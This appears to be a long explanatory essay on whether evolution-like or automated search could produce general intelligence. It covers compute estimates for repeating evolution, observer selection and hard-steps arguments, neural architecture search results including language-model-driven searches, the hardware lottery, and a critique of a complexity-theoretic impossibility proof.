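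Selection at each step greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If half of each generation survives to breed, selection makes the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice and can add at most about one bit of information to the genome per generation. At that rate, it could set 620 million bits in 620 million generations, a plausible number for a line of microbes and small animals over a few billion years. A blind search for one particular setting of the same bits would need about 2^(620 million) tries. Sex can raise the limit on selection by combining good variants from different parents.

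This calculation is an ideal case. Selection can settle bits one at a time only if each makes a difference before the others are right, as with Simon's clicking dials. Such a path does seem to exist for eyes. In 1994, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger calculated how a flat patch of light-sensitive cells could become an eye with a lens in 1,829 steps of 1%, each of which let the animal see more detail. On cautious assumptions, this would take fewer than 400,000 generations. Their model began with working light-sensitive cells and covered only the shape and optics of the eye. Nobody has traced a similar path from a simple nervous system to a human brain.

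A search also succeeds more easily if many different designs work. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made about six trillion proteins, each containing a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and looked for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that ATP synthase makes. There are about 10^104 possible stretches of that length, so they had tried roughly one in 10^91. They still found four unrelated families that bound to ATP, and estimated that about one random protein in 10^11 would. Binding to one molecule is far simpler than running an animal, and useful brains are surely much rarer. But the experiment shows that we can tell little about a search's chances from the share of the space it has tried, unless we also know how common working designs are.

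### What it would cost to repeat evolution

If evolution could produce general intelligence, perhaps engineers could produce it by running evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom asked how much computation this would take. They considered only the evolution of animals with nervous systems, and left out the long evolution of molecules and cells because engineers already have electricity and chips.

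Their estimate is based mainly on insects. There are about 10^19 insects, and giving each one the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons. They multiplied this by ten to account for all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals. Simulating a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second with a very simple model and 1.2 million with a realistic model of its electrical activity. More detailed models take up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, while models that treat whole groups of neurons together may need only about 1 FLOP per second per neuron.

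Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to repeat a billion years of evolution in one year. Their inputs produce the upper figure, but at the lower end they give 10^25 × 1 × 10^9, or 10^34, rather than 10^31. These figures are speeds, so they must be converted to totals before they can be compared with Cotra's estimate.

Cotra calls the same quantity the evolution anchor, which Epoch AI defines as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Sempere (2022) quotes her calculation in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Cotra assumes that our average ancestor was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP per second. She also assumes that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, which gives a total of about 10^25 FLOP per second. She rounds a billion years to 10^16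 seconds.

| Estimate | Units alive at a time | FLOP per second for each | Seconds | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 10^21 animals | 10^4 | 10^16 | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, simplest model | 10^25 neurons | 1 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's inputs, most detailed model | 10^25 neurons | 10^10 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^51 |

Two of the totals are close, but they rest on similar guesses about small animals, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, checked the figure differently. They estimated how much computation the energy Earth receives from the Sun could support if life turned energy into computation as efficiently as a human body or brain. The results, 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, are both slightly below Cotra's estimate. They regard these results as upper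 limits because the average organism is probably less efficient, and they describe their work as an unpolished draft.

The K computer, the fastest in the world shortly before Shulman and Bostrom wrote, performed about 10^16 FLOP per second. A machine a million times faster would need about 300 billion years to perform 10^41 FLOP, so directly repeating evolution is infeasible even on the lower estimates.

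Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection went into things other than intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select directly for problem-solving, use tests that gradually get harder, and stop testing a design long before the end of a natural lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom think this might save five, ten or 25 orders of magnitude, and they know of no good way to tell which.

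The total could be higher, because all these estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Sempere criticizes the evolution anchor on this point. Simulating every molecule would be hopeless, but Shulman and Bostrom doubt that anything close to this is necessary, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning might work better than a copy of nature.

Most AI developers choose an architecture themselves and then train it, rather than trying to repeat evolution. Cotra gives most weight to hypotheses in which engineers scale up architectures like those of 2020, and her middle estimates for these range from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP. The lowest is ten billion times smaller than the evolution anchor. The difference gives a rough idea of how much less computation a search may need if it starts from a design that already learns well.

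### Why our own existence is weak evidence

All these estimates assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. In one, good algorithms for intelligence are common, a smooth path of improvements leads to them, and most planets with life eventually produce something like us. In the other, such algorithms are so rare that only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces anything like us. In both cases, anyone who asks how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Because of this observer selection effect, we can't conclude from Earth's success alone that success is likely.

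What we can conclude depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from the fact that we exist. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only one in a hundred is after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number cancels this out, so heads and tails are equally likely.

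The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. This preference can outweigh almost any evidence. Even if biology made the one-in-10^1000 hypothesis look a trillion trillion times more likely than easy evolution, anyone who accepted the assumption should still be nearly certain that the hypothesis is false. Evolution cannot be too easy, though, or intelligence would usually appear earlier in a planet's history than ours did. Many people find it suspicious to learn so much about biology while hardly looking at it. The assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us must become certain that they exist.

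Under self-sampling, our existence doesn't favor either possibility, as long as we compare ourselves only with other intelligent observers. To decide between the two possibilities, we then need evidence the selection effect could not have produced.

### Evidence against extreme luck

Every step needed to produce an observer must have happened among that observer's ancestors, but it need not have happened in other lineages. If complex learning required extraordinary luck, we would expect to find it only in our own lineage. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed it separately, which is evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without such luck.

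The argument does not rule out luck before or after that stretch. All these animals inherited nervous systems from a common ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. That ancestor could also have had some less obvious advantage. Eyes, for example, evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which were present before the lineages separated. Later, human-level intelligence appeared only once. In slides on the subject, Shulman mentions that the ancestral brain may have been unusually easy to extend, and that the step from crow or chimpanzee to human may have been hard.

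The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is weaker evidence than it seems that such intelligence is hard to evolve. The first species to develop technology may take over the way of life that a second would need, and humans have driven many other animals to extinction.

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligence took about four billion years to evolve on a planet that will be habitable for only five or six billion. There is no obvious reason why intelligence should typically take about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, we would probably have appeared earlier. Carter concluded that it probably takes much longer, and that most Earth-like planets never produce intelligence.

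The same reasoning limits how *many* lucky steps there can have been. The economist Robin Hanson compares evolution to a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. Suppose some of the locks are hard, meaning they normally take far longer than an hour, and we hear only about the successes. In those cases, the hard locks all take about the same time on average, whether they normally take ten hours or a million years. The time left over at the end is similar too. If a lot of time is left, there cannot have been many hard locks.

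For *n* hard steps that must happen in order, the chance of finishing them all within time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*^*n*. Suppose life has had 4.4 billion years and Earth has another 1.1 billion left. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the fraction where it evolves as early as it did here is (4.4/5.5)^*n*, or 0.8^*n*.

| Hard steps | Share of successful planets at least as early as Earth |
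|---|---|
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 2 in 10 billion |

Hanson's result for seven steps is also 21%. A history with hundreds of extremely improbable steps is therefore very unlikely under this model. The model also implies that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The model cannot be used to estimate how hard any single step was, because a step with a chance of one in 10^1000 would leave the same traces in the timing as one with a chance of one in a hundred.

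The model also can't detect every kind of bad luck. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first kind to appear usually can't develop into a human-level brain and prevents a better kind from evolving. Such dead ends would make intelligence rare without affecting its timing on the planets where it does evolve. Engineers are less likely to get stuck this way, since they can abandon a design and start again.

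The model's main assumption is also in dispute. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in 2025 that there may have been no hard steps. Complex animals need oxygen, for example, and may have appeared soon after the atmosphere contained enough of it. If so, they appeared late because the planet changed slowly, and engineers building a computer don't have to wait for such changes.

Where any lucky step occurred in evolution matters as much to an engineer as how difficult it was. If it was the origin of life or of the first complex cells, a programmer can skip it. If it was the neuron, it may not matter much either, because simple programs already imitate neurons well enough for many purposes, though they might omit something important. A lucky step between ape brains and human brains would be more worrying, because it could involve the organisation that engineers are looking for.

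## Automated architecture search: finding good designs in large spaces

Researchers have used programs to design neural networks for decades, and the work grew quickly after 2016 under the name of neural architecture search. These searches are tiny compared with evolution, but researchers can draw designs from a space at random, train them and count how many work, which they cannot do with the history of life.

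### How a search works

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a search into three parts: the space of designs, the method of choosing which to try, and the method of scoring them. The program picks a design, trains a network of that design from random weights, and tests the network on data not used in training. It uses the scores so far to choose the next design, and continues until the budget runs out. An evolutionary search, for example, copies one of the best designs so far and makes a small random change to the copy.

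Most searches design one small block, called a cell, and build the whole network by repeating it. One widely used space comes from DARTS, a search method from 2018. Its cell for language has eight nodes in a fixed order. Each node takes the output of one earlier node, or the input to the cell, and applies one of four functions to it. The first node has one possible source, the second has two, and so on up to eight, so there are 1 × 2 × ... × 8 = 40,320 ways to connect the nodes. There are 4^8 = 65,536 ways to choose the functions, which makes about 2.6 billion possible cells in total.

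The DARTS space for images is larger. Each cell has four nodes, and each node combines two earlier outputs after applying one of seven operations to each. That allows 180 × 7^8 cells, or about a billion. A network uses two kinds of cell, so there are about 10^18 combinations, though some describe the same network.

Other spaces are small enough for researchers to train every design. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) allows five operations for each of six connections, which makes 5^6, or 15,625 designs. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes an earlier set, NAS-Bench-101, with 423,624 networks for classifying small photographs. Chris Ying and colleagues trained them all and reported that most got more than 90% of the test images right, so a design picked at random would probably do so too. The best got about 94%.

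The early searches took a lot of computing time because they trained each candidate in full. Li and Talwalkar list one that took 2,000 GPU-days and another that took 3,150, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day. By 2019, faster ways of scoring designs had reduced this to a few GPU-days.

### Why density matters more than size

Suppose a fraction *p* of the designs in a space are adequate. The chance that *n* random designs all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one adequate design, we need this to be 0.05, which gives

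*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, this is about 3/*p*.

| Density of adequate designs | Random trials for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 3 trillion |

The size of the space does not appear in the formula, so these numbers hold however large it is.

By the same formula, 300 random designs have a 95% chance of including at least one from the best 1% of the space. In the DARTS space for language, that 1% contains 26 million cells. How well a random search does there depends on how much better the very best of these cells are than the rest.

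### How close random search came

Li and Talwalkar suspected that elaborate search methods had looked good partly because their inventors had compared them with weak random searches, which tried only one design in one case and eight in another. They ran random search with about as much computation as DARTS, and added two ways to use that computation efficiently. With *early stopping*, every design gets a short training run, the best quarter train for four times as long, and so on. With *shared weights*, all the designs use a single set of weights, so the program can score thousands of them quickly and then retrain only the most promising.

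The language results are in perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average penalty in bits. A perplexity of 56 means the network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 56 equally likely words.

| Search method | Perplexity on language | Error on images |
|---|---|---|
| Random, earlier comparison (8 and 24 designs) | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random with early stopping (over 300 and over 700 designs) | 56.4 | 3.03% |
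| Random with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
| ENAS, as retested by the DARTS team | 58.6 | 2.91% |
| DARTS | 55.7 | 2.76% |

The random search with early stopping tried about one in nine million of the possible language cells and came within 0.7 of DARTS. With shared weights, random search did slightly better than DARTS on language and slightly worse on images. Chance affected these results, since a second run of the shared-weights search scored a worse 56.5 on language, where lower is better. A hand-designed network scored 54.4, better than all of these.

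The result could mean that good network designs are common, so almost any sensible search finds one, or that experts had filled the space with good designs before the search began. In the DARTS space for images, most of the operations are types of convolution and pooling that people had already found useful, and people also chose the overall layout and the training settings. The random search only had to arrange good parts. To find out which interpretation is right, researchers needed a space without those choices.

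### Starting from high-school mathematics

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built such a space in *AutoML-Zero*. They say that earlier spaces had "been constructed to be dense with good solutions". Each of their designs is a short program with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction, and learn from the right answer. The programs can use 65 operations that a student typically learns by high school, such as multiplying numbers or taking a sine. These operations don't include layers, calculus or a ready-made learning rule.

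Real and colleagues measured how common good programs are in this space by generating programs at random. The easiest task was to learn to predict a weighted sum of eight numbers. Only about one program in 10^7 did this as well as a standard method, and for another simple task good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. These figures overstate how common good programs are in the full space, because the researchers had to leave out operations that the solution didn't need and fix the length of each program to match a known solution in order to find any at all.

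Random search does well among arrangements of proven parts but badly among arrangements of basic operations, although both spaces are enormous. This strongly favours the view that experts had removed the bad designs from the first space.

An evolutionary search could still make progress. It kept a population of programs, picked ten at random, copied the best of them with a random change, and discarded the oldest. On the easiest task, it was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as good programs became rarer. When the task required a two-layer network, random search found nothing, while evolution found both the network and a form of backpropagation to train it.

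In larger experiments, the researchers started from empty programs and ran up to 10,000 processes at once. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network at telling pairs of image categories apart. The best program classified 84.1% of full-size images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network. Evolution reached it through a series of partial improvements, each useful before the next appeared, so the search had at least some of the feedback that the clicking dials provide in Simon's safe example.

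Some improvements also appeared repeatedly. When programs had little time to train, all 30 runs of the search produced a program that made smaller corrections as training went on, a technique engineers already used. With ten times as much training, only three of 30 runs did. The limited training time led separate searches to a similar solution, as similar demands may have done in the brains of birds and mammals.

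The search could get through so many failures because one processor core could test between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second. The winning programs were also very simple by the standards of useful AI. The search space could not express convolution, for instance, and because it had no loops, evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. Real and colleagues suggest that adding loops or reusable functions would make deeper designs easier to find, which would again put human knowledge into the language that describes the designs.

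### Searches run by language models

A language model can write the code for a network directly, so the space it searches is in principle every possible program. Because it was trained on many papers and programs, its proposals tend to resemble what people have found useful. A high proportion of them can therefore be good designs, even if good designs are very rare in the space as a whole.

The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the code and a program that scores results. The language model proposes changes to earlier versions, the scoring program ranks the new ones, and the best go into a database as starting points for further changes.

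*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small networks that classify the internal activity of a large model. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best the researchers thought possible. The new probes improved less on test data than their scores during the search had suggested.

In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether simple methods could match such complicated systems, as Li and Talwalkar had done for older methods. They used nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each. One baseline gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, on four of the nine problems. A second baseline, which also shows the model some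 earlier programs that ran successfully, did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so these counts could easily change.

On one problem, where lower values are better, all the searches had improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482. Changing the search space improved the value about 20 times as much as searching the original space had. The programs are not neural networks, but this result agrees with the earlier evidence that the choice of space can matter more than the choice of search method.

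Three larger searches have looked for new language model architectures. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) introduces Genesys, a system in which some language models propose designs, others criticise them, and others write the code piece by piece. Genesys tests many designs at a small size, then fewer and fewer at larger sizes.

The other two searches focused on *linear attention*. In a standard transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory at each token. Its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but the memory has to lose some details. Human researchers had already produced a series of such designs, including DeltaNet and Mamba2. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous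 Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called ASI-Arch, which started from DeltaNet. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) started from GDN2, a later descendant of DeltaNet.

| Search | Designs tested | Parameters during search | Parameters in largest test | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
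| Genesys | 1,062 | 14 to 350 million | 350 million | beat GPT-2 and Mamba2 designs on 6 of 9 tests |
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | 20 million | 1.3 billion | 0.97 points above DeltaNet, averaged over 14 tests |
| Liu and colleagues | 63 | 150 million | 1.3 billion | 0.6 points above the best rival in common-sense reasoning |

ASI-Arch used about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 830 GPU-days, which is less than the early searches took to design small image networks. Of its 1,773 designs, 1,350 (76%) beat DeltaNet in the small test, compared with one in ten million or less for random programs. The system reached this rate by changing designs that already worked, using notes on about 100 research papers. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas came from, and it attributed 52% to those papers, 38% to the system's earlier experiments and 10% to original invention. Among the 105 best designs,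 original invention accounted for under 7%.

The gain of 0.97 points is nearly three times Mamba2's gain of 0.34, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. In the same comparison, Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it, mostly because of one set of yes-or-no questions. Differences of under a point may therefore be partly chance. All the networks saw the same amount of text, but the five finalists trained 18 to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet, so with equal computing time DeltaNet could have learned from considerably more text. On six tests that the search had not used, the finalists' average gain was only 0.29 points. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same figures for its best architecture, so it is not an independent check.

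Liu and colleagues come closer to an independent check, because they are a different team working on the same kind of problem, but they did not retest ASI-Arch's designs. Their search used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each with a profile from a different scientific field. The best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory that supplies the same background information regardless of what the network is looking up. The network updates this memory first, then uses the main memory to correct the remaining error. Liu and colleagues gave each design the same amount of computation, so designs that needed more computation were trained on less text. At 1.3 billion parameters, Context-First DeltaNet had the best average in every category they tested, by small margins.

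They also found that the organisation of the search mattered. Their measure of improvement over GDN2 reached 1.04 with the full system, 0.76 when the agents took turns, and 0.54 without the scientific profiles. This seems to conflict with the success of simple baselines, but each version was run only once. The profiles also changed what the agents were likely to propose, and so, in effect, which part of the space the search explored.

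Other recent systems differ in how much a person supplies. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) first has a language model propose designs until they stop improving, then searches over alternatives for the parts of the best one. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) starts with no example network and no list of allowed parts. Its language model was still trained on text about networks, so the search, unlike evolution, does not start from nothing.

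No design from these searches is known to have replaced the transformer, which Cheng and colleagues call the de facto standard. Genesys compared its designs with a small GPT-2-style transformer, and neither of the linear attention searches included a standard transformer in its main comparison. The results are evidence that language models can improve a good design and that good designs are common near other good designs, but they do not show that a search can find a replacement as different from the transformer as the transformer was from earlier networks.

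### Expensive trials and misleading ones

The sampling formula gives the number of trials, but the computation a search requires also depends on the size of each trial. Training a language model takes computation roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. In the search by Liu and colleagues, a small trial used 150 million parameters and about 15 billion tokens, and a large test used 1.3 billion parameters and about 100 billion tokens. One large test therefore took about 58 times as much computation as a small trial, or nearly as much as the whole search. If a full-size trial cost $50 million, the 2,995 trials needed at a density of one in 1,000 would cost about $150 billion.

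Engineers therefore use small trials to predict which designs will do well at full size, but the predictions are sometimes wrong. Liu and colleagues' scores for common-sense reasoning include those of three human-designed architectures, GDN2, GDN and KDA.

| Architecture | Accuracy at 150 million parameters | Accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GDN2 | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| GDN | 42.9% | 53.7% |
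| KDA | 41.9% | 53.9% |
| Context-First DeltaNet | 43.3% | 54.5% |

The order of the three human designs is reversed at the larger size, so an engineer who kept only the best small network would have kept the design that ended up last. The differences are small, so chance may explain some of the reversal.

Short training runs can mislead in the same way. Li and Talwalkar ran DARTS four times and trained the best design from each run for longer. The design that was ahead after 100 passes through the data was last after 600, and the one in third place finished first.

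A quick test can also measure the wrong thing. During their search, Liu and colleagues used a quick substitute for a test of whether a network can find a fact in a long text. The new design scored 50% on the substitute, compared with 29% for GDN2. On the full test, the scores were 30% and 26% with networks of the same size, and 67.3% and 66.9% at 1.3 billion parameters.

Searching makes such errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will typically be about 3.2 points above the average, even though that design is no better than the others. Gideoni and colleagues found this effect in searches for "scaffolds", procedures that combine several calls to a language model to answer competition mathematics questions. The searches scored each scaffold on only three passes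 through the questions. When the researchers tested the winning scaffolds on ten passes, their scores fell, and a simple majority vote among the model's answers did better than any of the scaffolds.

### Whether architecture matters at scale

If all reasonable architectures performed equally well given the same data and computation, searching for a better one would hardly be worthwhile. There is some evidence that they do. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a transformer's shape makes little difference if its total size stays the same. The average error of a transformer with six very wide layers was within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

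More surprisingly, even designs with different parts can perform similarly. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks with data and computation comparable to those used for the best vision transformers, and the two kinds of network performed about equally well on a standard set of photographs. The result challenged many engineers' belief that transformers had overtaken convolutional networks in vision because they made better use of huge datasets.

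Other comparisons show clear differences. Kaplan's team also tested LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones, where a network has to use more of the preceding text. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures across a wide range of sizes and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. The standard transformer improved most reliably as it grew, although other designs beat it at some sizes.

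A small difference in how fast two designs improve can reverse their ranking as computation grows. Suppose design A halves its error each time its computation increases a hundredfold, while design B starts with 20% more error but halves it with each fiftyfold increase. B overtakes A after computation has grown about 930 times. A search that compared them only below that point would discard B, even though B is better with more computation.

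Designs with equal average scores can also differ in particular abilities. In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained language models with eight billion parameters on the same data. A pure Mamba model did as well as a transformer on many tasks but was worse at copying from its input, for example when looking up a number in a phone book. A model with mostly Mamba layers and a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

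So several quite different designs can do a job about equally well, which counts against the idea that only one organisation works. But the researchers chose networks that had already succeeded somewhere, because designs that fail their first tests rarely get a full comparison. The similar performance of these networks is therefore little evidence of how common good designs are in a larger space.

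### The hardware lottery

A design may also fail its first tests because it doesn't suit the available chips. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, called this the *hardware lottery* in a 2020 essay. She argued that a research idea can win because it fits existing hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to them, so anyone who judged neural networks by their results in 1995 would have underestimated them. They took off only after researchers began to use graphics chips, developed mostly for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, among other things. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same job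 with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips.

The transformer benefited from the same chips. During training, it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, using the large matrix multiplications that graphics chips do well, while an LSTM has to finish each token before starting the next. Capsule networks, by contrast, ran inefficiently on existing chips, as Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google showed in 2019. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had proposed them in 2017 as a better way to represent how the parts of an object fit together.

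Automated searches build the hardware lottery into their rules. ASI-Arch stops any design that takes more than twice as long to train as DeltaNet, and Liu and colleagues reject any that takes 1.2 times as long per step as GDN2. These limits are sensible because an adequate design has to work within a budget. But they depend on speed with current chips and software, so a different chip would change which designs are adequate, and therefore their density in the design space.

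This matters for designs that imitate the brain's mechanism, such as spiking networks, where pulses come at irregular times and most units are silent at any moment. A graphics chip works best when it does the same calculation on large blocks of numbers, so it gains little from units being silent. Companies have built chips specially for spiking networks, but far fewer people use them, and the software is less developed. The weak results of spiking networks so far could mean that they are a poor design for general intelligence, or that they are held back by the available hardware, as convolutional networks were in 1989. We can't determine which from a search that runs only on graphics chips.

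## Two arguments that the search cannot succeed

Two groups of researchers have argued that every search for a human-level machine must fail. One argument comes from the theory of computation and concerns learning from examples, and the other comes from the mathematics of complex systems. If either is right, better chips would not help engineers.

### Learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that building a machine with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. This means that as the situations the machine must handle become more complex, the work of building it grows so fast that nobody could finish it. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build such a machine under ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect error-free examples of what people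 do in different situations and can use any learning method, even one that nobody has invented yet.

Van Rooij and colleagues call this task *AI-by-Learning*. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, and *B* is a fixed set of possible behaviours. In each situation, a person might display some of these behaviours, which form the smaller set *B*ₛ. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, no longer than a limit *K*, for which

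Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program picks a human-like behaviour in a randomly drawn situation, and the fraction on the right is the same probability for a random pick. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a random pick succeeds 1% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that by only the small margin *ε*(*n*). This margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*². The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success shrinks no faster than such a power.

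Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made Ingenia's task this undemanding. If even that task is infeasible, learning to behave like a person from messy real data must be at least as hard.

### From a fast learner to an impossible one

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the size *n* is 100, a fast method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 steps, while a slow one that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, such as an enormous sudoku. Such a method would also break state-of-the-art encryption (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

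The proof uses an NP-hard problem called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Somebody supplies strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true:

- a fast program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly
- no program of that length does appreciably better than guessing.

The task is to find out which case holds. "Appreciably" has an exact meaning here. For strings of 10,000 bits, the definition might limit the best program in the second case to an advantage over guessing of 1/2^100, which is less than one in 10^30. Although the two cases are very different, Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 work implies that telling them apart is NP-hard.

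Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the labelled strings, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviours.
2. Test the program it produces on new strings.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If that program does better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

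The method must sometimes find a program that beats guessing if a perfect program exists, and it has nothing to find if none does. Suppose it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and its successful programs are right 50.01% of the time. About 30,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and a few billion test strings for each program are enough to tell 50.01% from 50%. These numbers are large, but they grow only as powers of *n*, so the procedure counts as fast. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore give a fast method for an NP-hard problem, which almost nobody believes is possible.

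### What the authors conclude about existing AI

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems cannot have solved AI-by-Learning, because engineers built them in a feasible amount of time. They call these systems "decoys". However much the systems improve, they will be wrong in exponentially many situations, and tests that make them look human are not strict enough. The researchers consider it astronomically unlikely that anything like a human mind will be built within the next few decades, and they extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because each also has to work in an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not avoid the result either, because a fast way to make the pieces and put them together would be a fast way to make the whole.

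The Dutch trade publication Computable took the result to mean that there will never be enough computing power to create human-level general intelligence by machine learning. A more careful report in Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch journal of language and literature, covers a talk by van Rooij and states that learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

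The strong conclusion is hard to reconcile with such a low bar. A random string of 20 words is almost never a sensible answer to a question, so a language model that answered sensibly one time in ten would do far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, so success at today's sizes does not refute it. But NP-hardness alone does not determine the size at which a problem becomes infeasible, and the situations people can handle are also limited in size.

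The theorem is also about imitating people, so even a flawless proof of it would not rule out general intelligence of another kind. Deep Blue won at chess without choosing its moves the way people do, and a machine could likewise reach many goals in many environments while behaving quite unlike a person.

### Human behaviour is not an arbitrary pattern

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a more basic problem. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, they use a symbol for the situations people meet and how they behave in them, but in the proof the same symbol stands for whatever labelled strings Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. These strings can follow almost any pattern.

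The difference matters at the first step of the procedure. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. In chess, for example, a player's moves nearly always obey the rules. A method that relies on such structure may fail on arbitrary labelled strings even when a perfect program exists. We could not then infer from its failure which case we are in, so the contradiction disappears.

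In the appendix to the original paper, the method must work for any distribution. The proof is valid on that reading, but AI-by-Learning then means learning any pattern from examples. Guerzhoy notes that computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions cannot be learned in this sense.

He also shows that the same proof leads to an absurd result. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs labelled by what they show, the mathematics does not change, so the proof would imply that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. But a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. Photographs remain orderly however many pixels they have, which answers a defender who might say that the theorem concerns ever larger images.

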